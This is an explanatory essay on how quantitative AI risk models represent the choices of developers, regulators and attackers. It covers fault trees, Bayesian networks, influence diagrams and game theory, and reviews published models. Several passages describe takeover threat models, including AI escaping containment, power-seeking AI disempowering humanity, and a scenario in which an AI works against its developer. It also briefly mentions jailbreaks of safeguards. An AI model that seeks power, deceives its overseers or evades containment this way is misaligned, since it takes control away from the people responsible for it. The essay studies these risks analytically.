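# Chance nodes or decision nodes: how AI risk models represent the choices of developers and governments

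## Risk networks, chance nodes and decision nodes

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes a global disaster, for example because people lose control of a very capable system or because someone uses one as a weapon. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, so analysts who want to estimate the probability break the catastrophe into steps and estimate how likely each step is. They then combine these estimates using a risk network, which is a diagram of events and conditions linked by arrows or logic gates.

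Some of the steps are technical, such as whether a safeguard works, and others depend on what people do. AI companies may race, meaning that they rush to release their systems before their rivals do. Governments may or may not regulate them, and both may spend a lot or a little on security. Analysts often assign probabilities to these conditions too, just as an engineer does to a valve sticking. But unlike a valve, a company chooses how to act, and it decides whether to race by considering what other companies and governments are likely to do. Analysts of terrorism and climate change faced the same difficulty before AI analysts did.

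### From component probabilities to the probability of a catastrophe

The fault tree is a risk network that came out of the American aerospace and missile programmes of the early 1960s. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, explain the method for NASA engineers and describe how the agency nearly gave up on it. An early calculation gave such a low chance of getting astronauts to the Moon and back that NASA avoided quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986.

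The analyst starts from one undesired event, the top event, and works backwards to whatever could bring it about. Logic gates join the levels. Under an AND gate the upper event occurs only if all the lower ones do; under an OR gate any one of them is enough. At the bottom sit the basic events, which the analyst does not break down further and which carry the probabilities. A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of basic events that suffices for the top event. To get the probability of the top event, the analyst multiplies the probabilities within each cut set and then adds up the cut sets. (The sum comes out slightly too high if two cut sets can occur together, but for rare failures the error is tiny.)

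One of the handbook's examples is a chain of three events on a spacecraft: hydrazine fuel leaks from the pump, the leak is large enough to explode, and something ignites it. All three must happen, so they go under an AND gate. The probability of the second event is conditional on there being a leak, and the probability of the third is conditional on a leak of that size.

An AI catastrophe fits the same form. The three nodes are whether a developer races, whether its safeguards fail, and whether a catastrophe follows. The numbers here are invented. The developer races with probability 0.5. If it races, it tests in a hurry and its safeguards fail with probability 0.3; if it does not race, they fail with probability 0.1. Failed safeguards lead to a catastrophe with probability 0.2, and working safeguards never do. A catastrophe can therefore happen in two ways, with or without racing, and the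 probability of each is the product of the probabilities along its path. *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) gives this rule for any path through a probability tree.

| Does the developer race? | Probability | Safeguards fail | Harm follows | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| No | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

The two products add up to 0.04, a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe.

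Conditional probabilities are easy to get badly wrong. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of three backup components, each of which fails once in a thousand times. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion times. But suppose 1 per cent of failures have a cause that hits all three, such as a manufacturing flaw that the inspectors missed. All three then fail together once in a hundred thousand times, which is ten thousand times as often. Racing would be a common cause of this kind if a developer in a hurry skimped on several safeguards at once, and an analyst who multiplied the separate failure rates would miss it.

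The handbook covers human actions, but mostly mistakes. For example, a technician leaving a valve closed after a test is a basic event with a probability. Analysts generally leave out "errors of commission", inappropriate actions that make an emergency worse, because it is hard to bound what someone might do and to estimate its probability. Unlike a technician's slip, though, a decision to race might depend on the result of the analysis.

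A Bayesian network does the same job as a fault tree with fewer restrictions. As Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, define it, each node is a variable, which may have two values or many, and arrows run from each variable to those that depend on it directly. Every variable has a table of probabilities given its "parents", the variables that point to it. Multiplying the tables gives the probability of any combination of values:

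P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

For the toy model this is P(race) × P(failure | race) × P(harm | failure), as in the rows of the table. The calculation can also be reversed. If a catastrophe has happened, the probability that the developer raced rises from 50 per cent to 0.03/0.04, or 75 per cent.

A Bayesian network cannot contain loops, so following the arrows away from a variable must never lead back to it. Suppose an analyst draws arrows in both directions between two developers, A and B, with one table for A given B and another for B given A. If A races exactly when B races, but B races exactly when A does not, no set of probabilities fits both tables. If each races exactly when the other does, the tables are compatible, but they fit any probability that both race, from zero to one.

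Fault trees have the same limit, and Stamatelatos and colleagues advise analysts to cut the loop. Where system A sends a signal to system B and B sends one back, the tree for A's failure includes faults that start inside A or inside B, but not a failure of B that A caused. Another way to remove the loop is to spread the variables over time, so that developer A's conduct this year affects developer B's next year and all the arrows run forwards. This works if the developers really do take turns, but doesn't help much if each acts on a guess about what the other is about to do.

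### Observing and intervening

The likelihood of harm if a developer turns out not to race can be quite different from the likelihood if a rule stops the developer from racing. The first case is an observation, while the second is an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside.

In the toy model as it stands, the answers agree, at 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 per cent. They differ once something else affects both racing and failure. Suppose that half of all developers are careful and half are careless. Careful developers race 20 per cent of the time and careless ones 80 per cent. A careful developer's safeguards fail with probability 0.1 if it races and 0.05 if it doesn't. A careless developer's fail with probability 0.35 if it races and 0.3 if it doesn't. The earlier numbers still hold, since half of developers race and the failure rate is 0.3 among those that race and 0.1 among the rest.

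A developer that turns out not to race is probably careful, so the chance of harm is still 2 per cent. A ban on racing, however, stops careful and careless developers alike, without making the careless ones careful. The failure probability under the ban is the unweighted average of 0.05 and 0.3, which is 0.175. The ban therefore lowers the chance of harm from 4 per cent to 3.5 per cent, a quarter of the reduction that seemed likely from the observed figures.

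Vonk and colleagues write an intervention with a "do-operator", which distinguishes P(harm | no racing), here 2 per cent, from P(harm | do(no racing)), here 3.5 per cent. To compute the effect of an intervention, the analyst removes the arrows into the variable, fixes its value and leaves every other probability table unchanged. Their own example is military deterrence. A state's military strength affects both how openly it threatens retaliation and whether anyone attacks it, so an analyst has to adjust for strength before concluding that the threat prevented an attack.

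Leaving every other probability table unchanged is reasonable when modelling pumps, but when modelling people it requires the substantial assumption that rivals and regulators will behave the same way after the rule comes in as they did before.

### Decision nodes and utility nodes

Every variable so far has been a chance node, which means the analyst treats its value as uncertain and assigns probabilities to it. At a decision node, an actor with stated aims and information chooses the value. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) distinguish the two by whether the variable is determined by factors outside the model or by decisions that the model informs. A utility node holds a number for how good each outcome is for the actor.

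Adding decision and utility nodes to a Bayesian network gives an influence diagram. Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy (2011), in *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams*, trace the first use of these diagrams to 1973, when a group at the Stanford Research Institute modelled political conflicts in the Persian Gulf for the US Defense Intelligence Agency, to see whether more resources should go into intelligence. An arrow into a chance node has the same meaning as in a Bayesian network, and an arrow into a utility node shows that the actor's payoff depends on that variable. Arrows into a decision node instead show what the actor knows when it chooses.

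Solving the diagram means finding the strategy with the highest expected utility. The analyst can work backwards from the last decision, averaging over whatever the actor will not know and then picking the option with the best average. Bielza and colleagues go through the case of an electricity company that can build a conventional reactor, an advanced one or none, and that cares only about expected profit. The conventional reactor earns $8 billion with probability 0.98 and loses $4 billion with probability 0.02:

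0.98 × 8 − 0.02 × 4 = 7.76

The advanced reactor earns $12 billion if all goes well (probability 0.66), loses $6 billion in a limited accident (0.244) and loses $10 billion in a major one (0.096):

0.66 × 12 − 0.244 × 6 − 0.096 × 10 = 5.496

Building nothing yields zero, so the company should build the conventional reactor. Before choosing a reactor, it must also decide whether to pay $1 billion to test the advanced reactor's components. The test comes back excellent with probability 0.6, which raises the expected profit of the advanced design to $10.043 billion. After any other result, the company would still build the conventional reactor, with an expected profit of $7.76 billion. Testing first is therefore worth 0.6 × 10.043 + 0.4 × 7.76, or about $9.13 billion, before the fee and $8.13 billion after it. This is more than the $7.76 billion expected without the test, so the company should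 pay for it, but it should not if the fee is $2 billion.

This calculation works out what the company will do, and the result changes when the costs change. It needs no prior probability that the company builds an advanced reactor or runs the test. The same thing happens in the toy model if "the developer races" becomes a decision node. The 0.5 probability of racing disappears, leaving a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe if the developer races and 2 per cent if it does not. The analyst now has to find out what racing is worth to the developer and how much of the harm it would count as its own loss.

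An influence diagram has only one decision-maker and represents everyone else's choices as chance nodes. In the deterrence case, Vonk and colleagues model the defender's message as a decision node and the enemy's attack as a chance node. They also describe multi-agent influence diagrams, in which both sides have decision nodes.

### Several actors who choose

In game theory, the enemy is a strategic actor, meaning that its best choice depends on what it expects others to choose. An actor's best response is the choice that serves it best, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, possibly randomised, in which each actor's choice is a best response to the others', so no actor can gain by changing only its own choice.

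Vonk and colleagues reduce deterrence to a two-by-two game. A defender has threatened to retaliate against any attack, and either means it or is bluffing. The adversary chooses whether to attack without knowing if the threat is a bluff. Each cell below gives the defender's payoff, then the adversary's.

| | Adversary attacks | Adversary holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Defender means it | −1000, −1000 | 1, −1 |
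| Defender is bluffing | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the adversary attacks, the defender does better to have bluffed, with a payoff of −1 instead of −1000. If the adversary holds back, the defender does better to have meant the threat. The adversary does best to hold back when the threat is real and to attack when it is a bluff. So if neither side randomises, there are two equilibria, one in which the threat is real and the adversary holds back, and one in which the defender bluffs and the adversary attacks. The payoffs alone don't determine which will occur.

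If the actors can randomise, there is a third equilibrium, in which the defender intends to carry out its threat with probability 1 in 1,000 and the adversary attacks with the same probability. These probabilities depend on the payoffs. If each side's loss from a clash were 100 instead of 1,000, both would rise to 1 in 100.

If the best responses were written as probability tables, they would form a loop, which a Bayesian network does not allow. Each player's choice depends on the other's, since the defender is sincere exactly when the adversary holds back, and the adversary holds back exactly when the defender is sincere. Finding an equilibrium solves for both choices together, without removing either dependence. This requires utilities for every player, which Vonk and colleagues describe as demanding to elicit. They take no position on the long-running debate over whether real actors are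 rational enough for such an analysis.

Risk analysts model people's choices both as chance events and as decisions, sometimes for the same threat. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) notes that the US Department of Homeland Security has assessed nuclear terrorism with probabilistic risk assessment, the family of methods that includes fault trees. The report also lists game theory as a standard approach to intelligent adversaries.

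Racing, regulation and security spending are also choices, and people disagree about whether an analyst loses anything important by assigning them probabilities. Some argue that nothing important is lost, because a probability can express doubt about a choice as well as it can express doubt about whether a valve will fail. Others argue that the analyst may lose enough to make the model's conclusions wrong.

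## How published AI risk models represent developers and governments

Analysts who build AI risk models treat the choices of developers and governments in five ways. They may give a choice a probability, like the toy model's 50 per cent chance of racing, or make it a decision node. They may assume one option, such as no government intervention, and calculate everything else on that basis. They may write a separate scenario for each option, or they may leave the choice out. A single model can combine several of these treatments.

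### Models from before 2025

Barrett and Baum's model of 2016, ASI-PATH, concerns a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than humans in all respects, that takes control from humanity. The story starts with a "seed AI" that can improve itself repeatedly. Six conditions must all hold for a catastrophe:

- a takeoff from seed AI to superintelligence is possible
- somebody creates a seed AI
- containment fails
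- people fail to make the AI's goals safe
- the AI doesn't make its own goals safe
- nothing deters it from acting unsafely

Barrett and Baum gave none of these a number, because they thought that estimating the parameters rigorously would take a lot more research.

Five interventions are decision nodes: review boards for risky research, encouragement of safety research, enhancement of human abilities, confinement of the AI, and "enforcement", in which one AI stops another from becoming dominant. Arrows run from these nodes to the chance nodes. The review board node, for example, has a separate arrow to each route by which people might build a seed AI. A board might find it easier to stop a large, dedicated project than an AI that emerges from the internet.

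The creation of a seed AI is a random variable, even though somebody would normally have to decide to build one. So are several other choices by developers, including making no attempt at safe goals and building a superintelligence without containment, which each have a node. Barrett and Baum suggest that developers might skip containment because they can't do it, don't expect it to work, or want their AI to gain the advantage. If a review board changed a developer's mind about any of these choices, the diagram could only show that as a change in a probability. The text mentions a race between projects as a possible reason to launch early, but the diagram has no node for racing.

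The decision nodes in Barrett and Baum's model aren't assigned to particular actors. Barrett and Baum list governments, companies, universities, funders and researchers among those who could carry out the interventions, but the diagrams have no utility nodes to represent these actors' preferences. With numbers filled in, the model could be used to estimate how much a review board would reduce the risk, but not to predict whether a government would set one up or whether developers would respond by moving abroad or working in secret. Barrett and Baum discuss both responses in the text and suggest an international treaty to address developers moving abroad.

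In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith assigned probabilities to six premises about the years up to 2070. The premises concern AI systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see how power would help them. Each probability is conditional on all the premises before it.

| Premise | Probability | Choices it depends on |
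|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | Investment in research |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | What developers, customers and states want |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Mostly technical |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Whether developers deploy them |
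| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 40% | How governments and companies respond |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | None |

Multiplying the six gives about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

None of Carlsmith's premises states that a company decides to deploy a dangerous system. The second is about incentives to do so, and the fourth is about how deployed systems behave, so the decision is implicit in the fourth premise's 65 per cent. Carlsmith discusses the decision in his text, including how competition could lead developers to deploy systems that they know to be risky. As a hypothetical split, an 80 per cent chance that somebody deploys the systems and an 81 per cent chance that they then do the damage would multiply to about 65 per cent. A treaty that halved the chance of deployment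 would then halve the risk of catastrophe, provided the other numbers stayed the same. The case for the treaty would be different if deployment were certain and the whole 65 per cent were about the systems' behaviour, but the published figure would be the same.

Clarke, Cottier and colleagues (2022) drew a much larger map in *Modeling Transformative AI Risks* (MTAIR). Its nodes are hypotheses that AI safety researchers disagree about, and its arrows show how each bears on the others. The team meant it as a basis for later quantification. One of the uncertain hypotheses is whether people manage to correct course as problems appear, so MTAIR also treats the conduct of developers and governments as something to estimate rather than a decision made by an actor in the model.

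### Attackers, safeguards and defenders

More recent quantitative work has concentrated on misuse, where the person making the harmful choice is usually an attacker. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a method for the research organisation SaferAI that multiplies four factors:

expected annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

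The first two factors, how many people decide to attack and how often they try, reflect human choices. The method estimates the probability of success by breaking an attack into steps, some of which are combined with AND and OR gates, as in a fault tree. It also has a "CHOICE" gate for cases where the attacker can use only one of several techniques, such as smuggling data out through an internet connection or on an insider's USB stick.

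The analysts first use past attacks to estimate a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help. They then ask experts how AI would change the factors, using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Each expert imagines an AI that can reliably solve a particular task and all easier ones, but usually fails at harder ones. The expert might then estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to this AI would be to succeed in writing a certain type of malware. The experts answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, discuss their answers and revise them. Finally, the analysts run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges, to get a distribution for the total harm.

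All four factors therefore depend on what the AI can do and on the scenario, which specifies the type of attacker, the target and the method of attack. But the number of attackers doesn't depend on their chance of success. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more people would probably try if success became more likely, and say they made this simplification for computational reasons.

In an invented example, 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 5 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage, for an annual total of $50 million. A new defence that halves the success rate cuts annual damage to $25 million if nothing else changes. The total falls to under $19 million if a quarter of the attackers also give up, but returns to $50 million if they all try twice as often to make up for their failures. Leaving out the attackers' reaction could therefore lead a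 model to underestimate or overestimate the defence's benefit.

Under this method, the experts consider whether AI would tempt less skilled people to become attackers, so the estimate includes AI's effect on attackers' decisions. It includes the effect of a defence on those decisions only if the analysts ask about it separately.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, takes a similar approach with rougher numbers. As Murray and colleagues summarise it, the likelihood of a harmful scenario is the product of three terms:

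P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

The middle term represents the decision to misuse an AI, given that the capability exists. Assessors place the result in a broad band of likelihood instead of giving an exact figure.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the SaferAI method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The attackers range from hobbyists to the most capable states on a five-level scale. States at the top level are the attackers in an espionage scenario. In two other scenarios, the sabotage of small and of large infrastructure, the attackers are one level down, a level that includes state-sponsored groups. In all three scenarios, the models estimate the number of attackers and how often they attack.

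In seven of the nine scenarios, AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage above the baseline, but for espionage all the main factors fell. Murray and colleagues attribute much of this to their estimators. Human experts assessed the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. For the others, the team used large language models in place of experts. The models' estimates mostly showed AI making little difference to state spies or hindering them slightly, and had narrower ranges than the baseline. Where the baseline range was wide and lopsided, narrowing it lowered the average. The fall is therefore poor evidence that states would choose to spy less.

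The cyber models represent developers through an assumption about their safeguards. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have complete access to an AI's dangerous capabilities, either because they get round the safeguards or because they use a modified open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. They make this assumption because attackers were still able to "jailbreak" leading models, or trick them into ignoring their restrictions. They suggest that a later version could multiply the risk by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. That probability would replace the assumption, but it would still depend on how much developers spent on safeguards.

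The baseline accounts for existing defences, since they affect the chance that an attack succeeds. Murray and colleagues leave out how defenders would react to AI-assisted attacks, arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster. This is a reasonable simplification for AI that already exists, because the models cover only a year. But they also estimated the risk from a future AI that could do every task in the benchmarks. Defenders might have had years to prepare by the time such an AI arrived, so attackers' faster adoption is a weaker reason to hold defences constant. Murray and colleagues therefore present the rise in successful attacks as what to expect if defences don't improve.

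They also warn that attackers, defenders and the police keep adapting to one another. For example, the ransomware group Cl0p was known for both encrypting and stealing its victims' files, but now increasingly only steals them. Their solution is to keep revising the models and replace them when necessary.

### Risk thresholds and monitoring

Krystal Jackson and colleagues built a Bayesian network for *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares this network with the SaferAI method. The SaferAI method follows one attack through its steps, while the network represents the wider set of conditions that determine whether an AI-enabled cyber threat is above a level that calls for action. The network includes nodes for defensive capabilities and other controls, so an analyst can represent the balance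 between attack and defence.

This includes defenders in the model, but as variables with probability tables. If a company installs better security because it has seen more attacks, and that security then affects attackers, the model would need an arrow from attacks to security and another back. The network can't contain that loop without extensions, as its designers acknowledge.

They also warn that the tables can grow exponentially. If every variable has two values, a node with five parents needs probabilities for 32 combinations of their values, and a node with 10 parents needs them for 1,024. Experts would have to supply most of these probabilities because there is little historical data. If the network's result crosses a threshold, it could trigger a pause in deployment or a compulsory audit, but the analyst doesn't include the pause or audit among the conditions used to calculate that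 result.

Developers and their rivals are missing altogether from CENTRY, a system that Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, designed to monitor a single AI system after its release. They define risk as expected harm and split the total between three parts of the system:

R ≈ R(datasets) + R(hardware) + R(models)

CENTRY predicts how the AI will interact with its surroundings and compares the prediction with what happens. If the two differ, it estimates which of the three parts is likely to be responsible and updates its assessment of the risk. It can then change how the AI uses its data, hardware or models. Banerjee and Raju call this automatic adjustment "regulation", but it does not involve governments.

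The CENTRY paper acknowledges that its three components leave a lot out. The same AI can be more dangerous in one setting than in another, and the paper lists deployment context, human oversight and interactions among AI systems as further sources of risk that could be added. It calls the version with three components "a deliberately restricted first approximation". That seems fair for a tool for finding faults in one system, but it makes CENTRY a poor guide to the risk from a race, because a company's decision to cut back on human oversight has no component of its own.

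### One story, two endings

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a detailed fictional history of the next few years rather than a risk network. In it, a leading American developer finds evidence that its most advanced AI is working against it while a Chinese rival is close behind. A small committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to keep using the AI. In one ending, the committee keeps using it, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, the developer slows down and builds safer systems, and humanity survives, although a few people end up with enormous power.

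The committee's decision is a scenario branch, so it needs no probability, and readers can see what each option leads to. The endings also show how both governments react to the developer's decision. But those reactions are a writer's choice, and another writer could plausibly have China respond differently. To find the probability of catastrophe, a reader would still have to estimate the probability of each decision and of each ending given that decision.

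The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, also publishes forecasts of how quickly AI will advance. Some are conditional on progress being as fast as is technically feasible, which makes the pace of development a fixed assumption. If companies or governments decide to slow down, that condition no longer holds, so the slowdown doesn't refute the forecast. A reader who wants an unconditional date must also judge whether anyone will slow down.

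### Static models and reactions

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* grew out of a workshop with 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Some of its authors worked on the SaferAI models and on the threshold network, so some of its criticisms are of their own work.

One of these criticisms is that most current risk models are static. An analyst typically models one likely attack against a defender whose preparations are assumed in advance. Jackson and colleagues point out that attackers and defenders respond to each other during an attack, which may last weeks, and that both change their methods from month to month. A single representative attack might not describe even one year's risk well, and it would be a worse basis for a forecast covering several years.

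They mention several ways to include these reactions. Time-indexed nodes let this month's attacks influence next month's defences. A defender response function specifies the defender's action in each situation, such as spending 10 per cent more on security whenever attacks double. An analyst can also model the feedback between attack and defence explicitly. These methods are technically feasible, but they require many more parameters and make the results more uncertain.

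Correlations between parameters are a large part of the problem. Five parameters make 10 pairs that might be correlated, and 10 parameters make 45. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models assume that the parameters are independent, which is rarely justified. An AI that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at helping the malware avoid detection. But adding the correlations may introduce new parameters so uncertain that they defeat the purpose.

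Another option is agent-based modelling, in which the analyst simulates a population of attackers and defenders and gives each of them rules to follow. These models can include loops, because every agent can respond to what the others have just done. But the actors in an agent-based model or a response function are not necessarily strategic. If a rule makes firms spend 10 per cent more on security, they will do so even when it is a waste of money. To make them strategic, the analyst has to derive the rule from what the firms want and what they expect attackers to do.

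The approach that takes the least work is to keep the models static and replace them often. The workshop participants worried that the field lacks the resources to keep up. They suggested that analysts update a model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI. Analysts would then redo the calculation after a developer's release decision, without trying to predict that decision in the model.

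Jackson and colleagues also recommend using several models with different assumptions, and trusting a result more if the models agree. This works only for assumptions on which the models differ. If they all hold defences constant, or all take the developer's conduct as given, their agreement is no evidence that those assumptions are harmless.

### Who gets a probability

The table below classifies each choice by how the model represents it. "Probability" includes both chance nodes that don't yet have a number and estimates of how many people attack.

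| Model | Date | Actor and choice | Treatment | What the estimate is conditional on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Baum, ASI-PATH | 2016 | Unspecified actors: set up review boards, encourage safety research | Decision node | No estimate |
| Barrett and Baum, ASI-PATH | 2016 | Developers: create a seed AI, try to make it safe | Probability | The interventions |
| Carlsmith | 2021 | Developers: build and deploy; governments and companies: respond to damage | Probability | All earlier premises |
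| MTAIR | 2022 | Developers and governments: correct course | Probability | Other hypotheses in the map |
| *AI 2027* | 2025 | A developer and officials: continue or slow down | Scenario branch | No estimate |
| AI Futures forecasts | 2025 | Developers and governments: hold back progress or not | Fixed assumption | Progress as fast as feasible |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | 2025 | Attackers: misuse an AI | Probability | The capability exists |
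| Murray and colleagues, cyber models | 2025 | Attackers, including states: attack, and how often | Probability | Benchmark scores and the scenario |
| Murray and colleagues, cyber models | 2025 | Developers: protect the AI from misuse | Fixed assumption | Attackers have full access |
| Murray and colleagues, cyber models | 2025 | Defenders: react to AI-assisted attacks | Omission | No estimate |
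| Threshold network | 2026 | Defenders: security controls | Probability | The node's parents |
| Banerjee and Raju, CENTRY | 2026 | Developers and operators: deployment and oversight | Omission | No estimate |

Wherever attackers appear as separate actors, the models assign their actions a probability or a frequency. The three older models, which were meant to cover the whole path to a catastrophe, also assign probabilities to developers' choices. In the models from 2025 onwards, developers' choices are mostly assumed, represented as branches or left out. Governments are less prominent, appearing as possible sponsors of a review board in ASI-PATH, as part of the response to disaster in Carlsmith's fifth premise, and as attackers in the cyber models.

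Racing and regulation rarely have their own nodes with their own numbers. ASI-PATH mentions racing only in its text, Carlsmith includes it in his estimates for other premises, and the AI Futures forecasts are conditional partly on it. To estimate how much a law would reduce the risk, an analyst would often have to work out which of a model's existing numbers the law would change.

When authors explain how they treat an actor, their reasons are mostly practical. Murray and colleagues cite jailbreaks, attackers' faster adoption of AI and computational burden, while Banerjee and Raju present their omissions as a starting point. These are good reasons to keep a first model simple, but they don't show that the reactions these models leave out are small.

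Barrett and Baum are the exception, because their distinction between decisions that a model informs and factors outside it works as a general rule. Under that rule, building a seed AI is a chance event in a model for governments and a decision in a model for the company that might build one.

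## Whose choice the model is meant to inform

Barrett and Baum treat a variable as a decision node only if the model will inform the choice of its value, so another person's decision can be a chance node. A rival's launch date and whether a valve sticks are both chance nodes for a reader who controls neither.

A variable can therefore be a decision node in a model meant for one reader and a chance node in a model meant for another. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, makes the same point about decision theory in general: a proposition can describe an act in one decision problem and a state of the world in another. The point also applies to Barrett and Baum's model, in which all five interventions are decision nodes, although hardly any reader could carry out all five. A charity can pay for safety research but can't build restrictions into a company's hardware, so confinement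 of the AI would be a chance node in a version of the model for the charity.

### One network, four readers

Suppose the toy model of a racing developer gains one more node, for whether a regulator passes a rule that penalises racing. The numbers are again invented. The regulator passes the rule with probability 0.4. The developer races with probability 0.2 if the rule is in force and 0.7 if it isn't, so the overall probability of racing is still 0.5. As before, the chance of catastrophe is 6 per cent if the developer races and 2 per cent if it doesn't.

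| Reader | Decision node | Chance nodes | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside forecaster | None | The rule, racing | 4% |
| Regulator | The rule | Racing | 2.8% with the rule, 4.8% without |
| Developer | Racing | The rule | 6% if it races, 2% if not |
| Insurer | The terms of its policy | The rule, racing | 4% on current terms |

(Whether the safeguards fail is a chance node for all four.)

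The regulator doesn't need the 0.4, because the rule is its own decision. It does need the 0.2 and the 0.7, which describe how the developer will respond. The developer can discard those two numbers and work out what racing is worth to it with and without the rule. If it has to choose before it knows whether the rule will pass, it also needs the 0.4.

The insurer has to add a decision node for whether to require a safety test, a choice the regulator would model as a chance event. If the insurer covers a catastrophe for up to $100 million, its expected payout is $4 million. Requiring a test that halves the chance of the safeguards failing would reduce that to $2 million, provided the developer doesn't race more once it is insured.

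The four don't disagree about how the world works, but the forecaster's network may need arrows that the regulator's doesn't. A forecaster who thinks lobbying affects the rule should draw an arrow from lobbying to the rule. Spohn argues in *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will* that the person deciding should delete every causal arrow into their own action, as an analyst does when computing the effect of an intervention. He doesn't deny that the action has causes, but claims that only an observer, and not the person choosing, has reason to include them.

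### Four arrangements of developer and regulator

With two sides, an analyst can treat each side's choices as decisions or as uncertain. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, list the four combinations for a defender and a terrorist, as part of a dispute over a US bioterrorism assessment. With a regulator in place of the defender and a developer in place of the terrorist, they look like this:

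| Regulator's choices | Developer's choices | Who would want it | Result in the toy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Uncertain | The regulator | 2.8% or 4.8% |
| Uncertain | Decisions | The developer | 6% or 2% |
| Decisions | Decisions | Someone advising both, or predicting both from their aims | None until the analyst adds both sides' utilities |
| Uncertain | Uncertain | A forecaster or an insurer | 4% |

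Barrett and Baum's rule produces three of these directly. It produces the one with two sets of decisions only if both sides will use the model, as they might if a mediator were drafting an agreement between them. A regulator working alone isn't advising the developer, so under the rule the developer's choice is a chance node.

The regulator may still want to model the developer's choice about whether to race as a decision if it thinks that working out what the developer would gain predicts racing better than asking experts for a probability. Adversarial risk analysis is a compromise in which the analyst models the developer's aims and beliefs but uses them to produce a probability for the regulator's diagram.

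The rule allows, in principle, giving another actor's choice a probability, but it doesn't determine where that probability should come from or whether it will still be right after the regulator acts.

### Can a decision-maker predict its own decision?

An outsider can assign a probability of 0.4 to the regulator passing the rule. Philosophers disagree about whether the regulator can do the same while it is still deciding. Spohn (1977) held in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* that a model of someone's decision must not contain that person's probabilities for the acts they are choosing between. Levi defends much the same view under the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. A weaker version rules out only certainty about what one will choose, so it would let the regulator keep its 0.4.

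Spohn's simplest argument is that the probabilities a regulator assigns to its own choices are useless to it in deciding. It can compare its options by considering what each would lead to and how good or bad that would be, without knowing how likely it is to pick each one.

His other argument, which Levi developed, is about betting. A common way to measure someone's probability for an event is to find the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet on it. *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) gives the example of a bet that pays 200 and has a fair price of 90. The "betting rate" is 90/200, so the person's probability is 0.45.

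Now suppose the regulator would rather pass the rule than not, and someone offers it a bet that pays $100 if the rule passes. Levi's argument goes like this:

1. The regulator's probability that it will pass the rule is the same as its betting rate.
2. The regulator controls the outcome, so it can buy the bet and then pass the rule.
3. It wants to pass the rule anyway, so at any price below $100 the bet is free money. It should be willing to pay right up to $100, which makes its betting rate 1.
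4. The regulator is therefore certain that it will pass the rule.
5. If it is certain of that, then not passing the rule isn't a real possibility for it, and so isn't an option.
6. The same reasoning eliminates every option except the best, which leaves a theory of rational choice with nothing to rule out.

Levi avoids the problem by denying that the regulator should have a probability for its own choice. He doesn't say that having one is always incoherent. His argument depends on tying probabilities to bets and on wanting principles of choice that sometimes rule an option out. Someone could keep the probabilities without tying them to bets, but Levi thinks the probabilities would then serve no purpose in deliberation.

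In Spohn's version, a decision-maker has no stable betting rate for its own acts. Suppose the regulator would rather not pass the rule, and the difference is worth $10 to it. It would pay $90 for a bet that returns $105 if the rule passes, because the $15 profit makes passing the rule worthwhile. It would refuse to pay $1 for a bet that returns $6 if the rule passes, even though the odds are far better, because the $5 profit is too small. Only the size of the profit matters, so the bets don't measure a probability.

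Rabinowicz points out that Spohn assumes the regulator is certain of its own rationality. He also rejects the third step of Levi's argument, because a regulator willing to buy the bet and pass the rule as a package may not be willing to buy the bet by itself. At a price of $100, the regulator can't profit from the bet, so the slightest doubt about whether it will pass the rule is a reason to refuse. Levi answers that this doubt has no place in his example, because buying the bet and passing the rule is itself an option the regulator can choose. In his view, a regulator that isn't sure it will follow through is predicting its behaviour and has stopped deliberating.

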